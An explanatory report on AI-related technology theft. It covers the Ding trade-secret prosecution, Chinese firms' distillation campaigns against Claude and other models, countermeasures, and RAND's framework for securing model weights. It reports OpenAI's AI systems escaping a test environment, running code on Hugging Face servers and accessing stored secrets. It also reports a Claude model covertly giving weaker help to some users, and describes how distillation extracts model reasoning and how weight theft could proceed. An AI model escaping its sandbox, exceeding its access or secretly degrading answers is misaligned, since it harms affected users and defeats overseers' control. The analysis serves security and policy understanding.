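The indictment places all 14 counts between June 2022 and April 17, 2023. To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he already had the Chinese government in mind when he took the files, but his documented contacts with state bodies began months after the last upload. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from what he did the following autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

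Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably conclude that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022, because he later sought them out. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was on record. Chhabria answered that moving files Ding had already stolen wasn't a new theft, and that prosecutors hadn't presented the download to the jury as one.

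The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20, 2026. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it the secrets, according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

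The timing of Ding's approach to Lingang Group seems to have mattered most. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to serve government bodies could be enough, and a state-owned company does benefit from buying a better supercomputer. If Ding had courted Lingang Group before he copied the files, the case would have been much closer.

His incompetence also counted in his favour. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), by the lawyers Adams and Brown, also lists ineptitude among the things that can undermine proof of state benefit. It is hard to believe that someone who improvised his way through two start-ups had planned a partnership with the Chinese state 18 months in advance.

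Chhabria had been uneasy about the case from early on. Law360's *USA v. Ding* notes that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if it had involved a different country. But in June 2026 he rejected the defence's claim that prosecutors had removed potential jurors because of their Chinese descent. Later that month he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding took the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

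### Sentence and appeal

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had lost nothing and cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

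MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing against his conviction. Prosecutors can appeal against the August acquittal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the standard as demanding. Prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable jury could have found the required intent from the evidence at trial.

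### The sanctions of October 2026

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds, and a firm that one of those funds owns. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law doesn't require that the theft benefit a foreign government, so the acquittal didn't prevent the sanctions.

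The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network (2026), but they don't freeze the entities' property. They probably matter little to Zhisuan, because Chhabria thought Ding was incapable of getting the company running. Prosecutors had presented MiraclePlus at trial as one of the parties Ding deceived, but it has more to lose from the sanctions because it invests in many start-ups.

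The State Department had used the law only once before. In February 2026 it sanctioned a Russian national, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates for brokering secrets from another American company, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

### Why many sources still call Ding a spy

In the official announcement of the verdict, seven months before the acquittal, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, used almost the same words. Even the jury hadn't found that he acted on the government's behalf, since the charge didn't require it.

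Some later accounts repeat the error with less excuse. China Money Network's report on the sanctions, published two months after the acquittal, still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, more accurately described him as convicted of stealing AI technology, apparently to benefit Chinese firms. The case does not belong in a count of Chinese state espionage in AI unless an appeals court restores the verdict.

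### Private gain and state direction

As far as the trial evidence shows, nobody in Chinese intelligence recruited Ding, paid him or told him what to take. The Soviet officers of Line X worked from a list of their government's requests, whereas Ding, according to the prosecution, chose files to satisfy private investors. Investigators had Ding's devices, cloud accounts and years of his messages and still identified no handler, which makes a hidden one less likely, although an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't prove that no state link existed.

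The Chinese government mattered to Ding as a source of money. It had announced that it wanted AI computing infrastructure, its companies and local authorities had funds to spend on it, and a talent programme was open to people with foreign experience. A government that offers such rewards can attract stolen know-how without ordering the theft, and may never learn of it. This case doesn't support ITIF's description of state agencies and nominally private firms collecting intelligence together, though that description may be right in other cases.

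The thief's motive makes little difference to a company trying to stop such thefts, because an opportunist and a recruited agent can copy the same files in the same way. It matters more to a government deciding how to respond, because expelling intelligence officers, as NATO countries did with Line X, would not have stopped Ding.

### Other prosecutions

The acquittal undid what the FBI had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In the same year, prosecutors had trouble proving or pursuing a state link in two cases outside AI. In February 2026 a federal court in Washington acquitted John Rogers, a former adviser to the Federal Reserve, of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese intelligence agents, and convicted him only of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026).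 In July the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports. So a defendant's clear state ownership doesn't by itself make such a case easy to finish.

Theft charges are simpler to prove and can bring longer sentences than Ding's. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to one count of theft and was sentenced to 46 months, the Justice Department announced. His files covered technology for detecting missile launches, which may explain much of the difference. In an earlier Google case, which involved no foreign country, a judge sentenced former Uber executive Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in 2020 for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving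 car programme. The judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, according to the Justice Department.

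## The distillation campaigns named by US intelligence agencies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all Chinese companies, of copying AI models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Unlike Ding, who had to work at Google to copy its files, the companies needed only customer accounts, often in false names, and a great many questions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published a good deal of evidence that several of them collected its models' answers for training. There is much less public evidence for the agencies' further claims that distillation is the core of the companies' work and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

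### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised in 2015, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer. A company copying a rival's model usually sees only the text that the model produces, so its student learns less from each example and needs more of them.

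The copier first writes prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing software, and produces thousands of variations on them. One such prompt, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to reason completely and transparently. That prompt would look suspicious only when tens of thousands of versions arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The copier saves the answers and any reasoning the teacher writes out first (its chain of thought), discards the bad examples, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Each example adjusts the student's weights slightly, making it more likely to respond as the teacher did.

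The reasoning is the most useful part of a teacher model's output because it shows how the teacher got to its answer. Anthropic tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test built from real software bugs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent, according to the Chinese journalist 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

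A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student model's work. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student makes many attempts at a task and learns to repeat the ones that score well. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

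Most distillation is lawful and routine. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and many open-weight developers let anyone train on their models' outputs. DeepSeek trained and released several small models based on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, and R1's licence allows others to do the same.

The copier still needs its own base model and doesn't get the teacher model's code or training methods. It doesn't get the teacher's safeguards either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the company's experiments, a student model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

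### The accusations, from January 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. It gave no figures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has since named Alibaba as well and updated its count for Moonshot.

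| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used intermediaries that resell access through large pools of accounts. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's responses when Anthropic noticed it. After Anthropic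 released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is decent evidence, although outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same report to argue for chip export controls. But it named companies that could publicly contradict it, and getting some of the details wrong would embarrass it.

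The White House made its own accusation on April 23, 2026, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told federal agencies in a memo that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Some coverage made the accusation sound broader than it was. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opens with "China-backed actors", which implies state support, but then describes the memo as accusing mostly China-based actors.

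In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the "largest known distillation attack", according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The table's two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June figure works out to 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from June 6 to the end of July to reach 151 million. Either Alibaba more than tripled its copying around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic's first count missed a large part of the traffic. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts when the first was banned.

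According to the September report, Moonshot also collected answers by passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. In doing so, the two companies gave Anthropic sensitive information from the Chinese and Russian governments. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

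NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) covers more of the copied models than Anthropic could. It lists versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and dates the copying to "at least late 2024". The agencies accuse Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at programming and customer service, and StepFun of copying coding skills for its Step 4 model. They also say MiniMax used Anthropic's programming assistant for its own software work and tried to convince the assistant that it was a MiniMax product.

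The advisory probably isn't independent of the companies' reports, because Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities. The agencies give less detail about quantities than Anthropic does. They write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies they name, while Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone in three months. Anthropic has also reported attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and it named the phone maker Xiaomi, which isn't one of the agencies' six, among the companies that trained on Claude's answers.

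### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies write that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The agencies don't accuse the government of ordering or paying for the copying.

Awareness alone shows little, because OpenAI's accusation was in newspapers around the world in January 2025, and any government that follows the press had heard of the practice by 2026. The claim would be more significant if it meant that officials knew in late 2024, when the agencies think the copying began, or that the companies reported to them about it. The agencies haven't published evidence of either.

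Anthropic's findings make it less likely that the Chinese state closely directed the campaigns. An intelligence service running them would presumably have stopped Moonshot from sending a probable military user's surveillance footage to an American company. The state does influence what the companies want from the models. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude for harmless-sounding replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from subjects that China censors. But a company could do this to comply with Chinese law, without the state telling it how to get its training data.

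### The models on DeepSeek's list

The NSA, CISA and the FBI say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, before most of the twelve models existed.

| Listed source | Release | First DeepSeek version it could realistically have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
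| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

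The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't OpenAI product names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original V3 or R1.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1 and V3" loosely for everything DeepSeek released under those names through 2025. Even if so, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe, which ends in mid-2025. These errors don't clear DeepSeek, since it could have used every model on the list for a later version, but they matter for the two models that made it famous. The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure is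 for the original V3, which could have learned only from OpenAI's older models.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use its outputs for training. Moonshot needed no account to use it and broke no obvious rule. It's also unclear how the agencies know Moonshot used it, since a company can run the model on its own computers, where OpenAI keeps no logs. Perhaps Moonshot used a copy hosted by an American cloud service, or mentioned the model in public. The agencies may also have seen Moonshot's internal records, which would explain why they can describe how Chinese companies share subscriptions among their developers and test the answers they collect.

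### An estimate of the amount copied

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. The published scale can be roughly gauged by assuming that each exchange gave the copier 5,000 tokens of answer and reasoning. Anthropic's list price for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025 was $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is used here as the comparison for all four companies.

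| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at list price | Compared with V3's pre-training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | 150,000 | 750 million | $11,000 | 0.005% |
| Moonshot, to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | $255,000 | 0.1% |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | 13 million | 65 billion | $975,000 | 0.4% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | $11 million | 5% |

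The figure of 5,000 tokens is a guess. The agencies' reference to billions of tokens and millions of exchanges suggests closer to 1,000 per exchange, though a long programming task can produce far more. The cost estimate excludes prompts and is too low for Alibaba, which used the more expensive Opus models. At $25 per million tokens, its bill would be about $19 million. Actual costs could also be lower, because the advisory describes companies buying subscriptions in bulk to save money, and those using stolen cards pay nothing.

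For DeepSeek, the result is tiny. Even if Anthropic had missed 99 percent of DeepSeek's exchanges, the data would have cost about $1.1 million at list price, adding a fifth to the $5.6 million figure. The better objection to that figure is that it excludes earlier research, as DeepSeek itself acknowledged.

However, comparing the copied data with pre-training data understates its effect, because copied answers go mainly into post-training, which uses far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning V3 on 1.5 million examples, so 150,000 good ones would have made up a tenth of the set. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be more than eight times the size of DeepSeek's set, although many exchanges are failed attempts or single steps in a longer task. "Core" is therefore a poor description of how these companies build their base models, though it could fairly describe how Alibaba and MiniMax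 taught their models to write software.

### The replies from Beijing and DeepSeek

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a "neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use. It said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

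The comparison with American companies is only partly valid, because they distil Chinese models whose developers have published the weights and generally allow it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. The ministry's objection to those terms is more substantial. In the longer Chinese version of the statement, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson complains that some American companies abuse their market position to impose broad geographical restrictions on users, and that security agencies are now endorsing those private terms. Much of what the agencies call malicious is indeed a breach of a company's conditions of sale. The use of false identities and stolen credentials goes beyond that, and the ministry didn't address it.

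DeepSeek has given the most detailed answer of the six, though a year before the advisory. In a paper in Nature in September 2025, its researchers wrote that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by those models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Nature that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested to him that it worked well enough without them.

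### Account checks, shared warnings and hidden reasoning

American developers have tried to make copying harder. They can verify who is opening an account and look for use that no ordinary customer would need, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum. By October 2026 Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they started, according to 许. Bans alone achieve little when an intermediary has thousands of spare accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

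Developers can gain a lot by sharing what they find. Anthropic discovered that some accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about one intermediary can help several American companies disrupt several copiers. The advisory recommends extending this sharing to cloud providers and to services that resell many companies' models. Sharing only works if most of them take part, because a copier shut out of one model can switch to another that is less well protected.

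Anthropic has put most of its recent effort into hiding its models' reasoning. Customers no longer see the newer Claude models' full chain of thought, and accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which removes one way to extract the reasoning. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks attempts to make the model reveal it. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the estimate can cover only the copying that Anthropic detects.

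Measures against copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic explains on a help page that developers may have to change software that shortens or rewrites a conversation as it goes along. Researchers lose their clearest view of how models reason. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 10,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on a service that handles ten million, and customers pay for those requests. Anthropic also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who were paying for trillions of tokens, which is a reason to expect less effort to stop copying from companies that need the money more.

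### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. A copier who is refused knows to try again from another account, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may train on it and end up with a worse model.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues showed one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. Their method also estimates how much each token would harm a student model trained on it. The developer doesn't have the copier's model, so it calculates whether learning from the token would make a small stand-in worse at, say, mathematics. The developer's model, the teacher, then ranks tokens by log *p* + λ*d*, where *p* is the token's normal probability, *d* is the estimated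 harm and λ is a setting the developer chooses. When λ is zero, the answers are normal, and as it rises, the student learns less and the teacher makes more mistakes. In experiments on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered text did much worse than students trained on normal text, while the teacher's accuracy fell by a fairly small amount.

Those experiments used small models, and the student models were trained on whatever answers they received. But the agencies report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect this kind of countermeasure. Doctored answers have to pass these checks, just as the doctored technology that the CIA fed to the KGB had to pass inspection, and answers that pass may still be useful for training.

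The larger difficulty is that the developer may mistake an honest customer for a copier and give them subtly worse code or a flawed medical summary. Unlike a customer whose request is blocked, they don't know anything is wrong, so they can't complain and may act on what they received.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's documentation disclosed that it would give less effective help with developing competing frontier models, without notifying users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After protests, it apologised and made the safeguard visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected because secretly degraded answers could distort their evaluations of the model. WinBuzzer describes the hidden measures as a defence against distillation, but according to the documentation quoted by the software developer Willison (2026),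 Anthropic handled distillation attempts openly from the start. Three months later, the agencies recommended a tactic very similar to the hidden interference Anthropic had given up under pressure from its customers.

### Laws and sanctions

Existing law fits distillation poorly. The statute used for the October sanctions on Ding's company requires the theft of a trade secret, and a model's answers are hard to call secret when the developer sells them to anyone with an account. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because the developer takes steps to protect it. Breaking the terms of use is a breach of contract, and an American company could sue over it but would have trouble collecting from a defendant in China. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud anywhere, but the people responsible would be just as hard to reach.

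The Commerce Department could add the companies to its Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the department had added no company to the list for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that American AI companies' own defences made government action less necessary.

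Congress has focused on who may use the resulting models. A House bill of October 1, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to exclude models from ten Chinese developers, along with models derived from them through distillation or other means. Zhou points out that such rules could affect American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. Neither bill would stop anyone from copying Claude, and neither had become law when Zhou wrote.

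A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is the measure most likely to hurt the accused companies, though it doesn't mention distillation. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule covers sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

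### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The new defences provide a rough test of whether copying is the core of these companies' work. If it is, their progress should slow sharply once they can copy less. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article published by The Business Times, provides the first result. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but didn't. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027.

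That supports the view that distillation matters to Z.AI. But on November 23 the company released another model, GLM-5.4, based on one it already had. It says a new design lets this model match others with about three or four times as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). If this is true, Z.AI can still make progress through its own engineering. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, so compute seems at least as important to it as American models' answers.

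Anthropic worded its claim more cautiously in February than the agencies did in September, writing that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That seems about right for post-training, and for some companies more than others. Alibaba and MiniMax copied on a scale that must have shaped their models. The public evidence is thinnest for DeepSeek, whose R1 started the argument. It consists of a small number of exchanges and a list mostly of models that came out too late.

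## What it would take to keep weights and methods from a foreign state

Distillation gives a rival only part of what a model can do. To get the rest, a foreign state would have to steal the weights, and to build better models of its own, it would also want the training methods. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but if one had, the public probably wouldn't know. RAND has published the most detailed accounts of what it would take to stop a state. Weights could not be fully protected when RAND studied them in 2024, and methods are harder to protect.

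### The record of thefts and break-ins

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. Meta's and Mistral's models did leak, but apparently through people who had permission to use them.

But intruders have got into AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The safety report also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND cites press accounts from 2010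 of hackers who could have altered Google's source code, and others of a group that stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

In July 2026 OpenAI was investigating a more recent intrusion, in which its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the systems ran code on 41 servers at that company, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They also penetrated OpenAI's own network and accessed hundreds of stored secrets there. In computer security, "secrets" usually means passwords and keys. The AI systems started out on OpenAI's computers, so they skipped much of the work a foreign service would have to do. Still, the incident suggests that an attacker who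 gets inside a leading developer can penetrate much further.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not notice a break-in or may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did. Attacks by the most capable attackers are also the least likely to become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

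Suppose someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks such a theft would have had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. Since no case has become public, they should lower their estimate, but only to about 26 percent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 80 percent, they should lower it to about 8 percent.

The distillation campaigns are better evidence, at least about some companies. Alibaba almost certainly didn't have Claude's weights, because it would hardly have gone to such lengths to collect Claude's answers if it could have run Claude on its own computers. This doesn't show that the MSS lacked them, since an intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself.

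### Five classes of attacker

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from software flaws and exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can commit to a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
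| 1 | one, with limited expertise | days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist |
| 2 | one capable professional | weeks | up to $10,000 | professional hacker |
| 3 | ten professionals, or an insider | months | up to $1 million | criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100, with a state's resources | a year | up to $10 million | foreign intelligence agency |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | a leading cyber power's top-priority operation |

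Each security level is a set of defences meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. RAND is less confident about the top level. It says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most ordinary state operations, but only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

To assign defences to security levels, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. A defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may leave all eight open, and a state could get in through any one of them, however strong the company's other defences are.

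RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Only a handful of class 5 operations are under way. A developer's need for level 5 security therefore depends on whether a rival state would make its model one of those few targets.

A billion-dollar operation would cost more than the hundreds of millions needed to develop a leading system from scratch, so a state with enough chips and engineers might do better to train its own. But a state that is short of chips doesn't have that choice. RAND points out that intelligence services reuse their tools and staff, which makes one more operation much cheaper than its full cost suggests. It seems prudent to assume that China would make this effort for a model that could automate AI research, but it is less obvious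 that it would for an ordinary new release.

### Protecting the weights

At level 3, a company keeps its weights in a few central places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying hard. It runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and it has two independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

Level 4 requires four layers of security. At the most sensitive points, the company stops trusting software and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The chips should also keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, a technique called confidential computing. The company vets its investors and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

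Level 5 requires eight layers of security. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may approach them unsupervised. The company makes its own software and hardware or buys them from extremely reliable sources. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

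The exception for production use is large. A commercial model has to stay online, and RAND didn't think standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing hardware modules that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers. For their July 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who still listed such a module among the ten most important things to develop.

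The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 defences would stop anybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's framework is therefore more useful for planning defences against criminals than against China.

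### A terabyte and a conversation

A cap on outgoing data is one of the easiest of these defences to evaluate. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing it would take 100 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need almost three years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Compression weakens such caps by reducing the amount of data the thief has to move, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

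The cap also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. At its peak, Alibaba's copying campaign collected nearly 3 million answers a day from Claude. At 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per answer and about four bytes of text per token, that is 12 to 60 gigabytes a day, which would have used up the whole allowance by itself.

This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that legitimate users would barely notice, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Each description could be accurate for some machines. A tight cap suits a model that only the company's own researchers use, but a data centre that serves the public needs a much looser one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers before they leave the data centre, which would let the company lower the cap because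 text generally compresses better than weights do.

None of this protects a training method. A 300-word explanation takes up about two kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes could hold five million copies. A researcher could also pass the method on without using the company's network.

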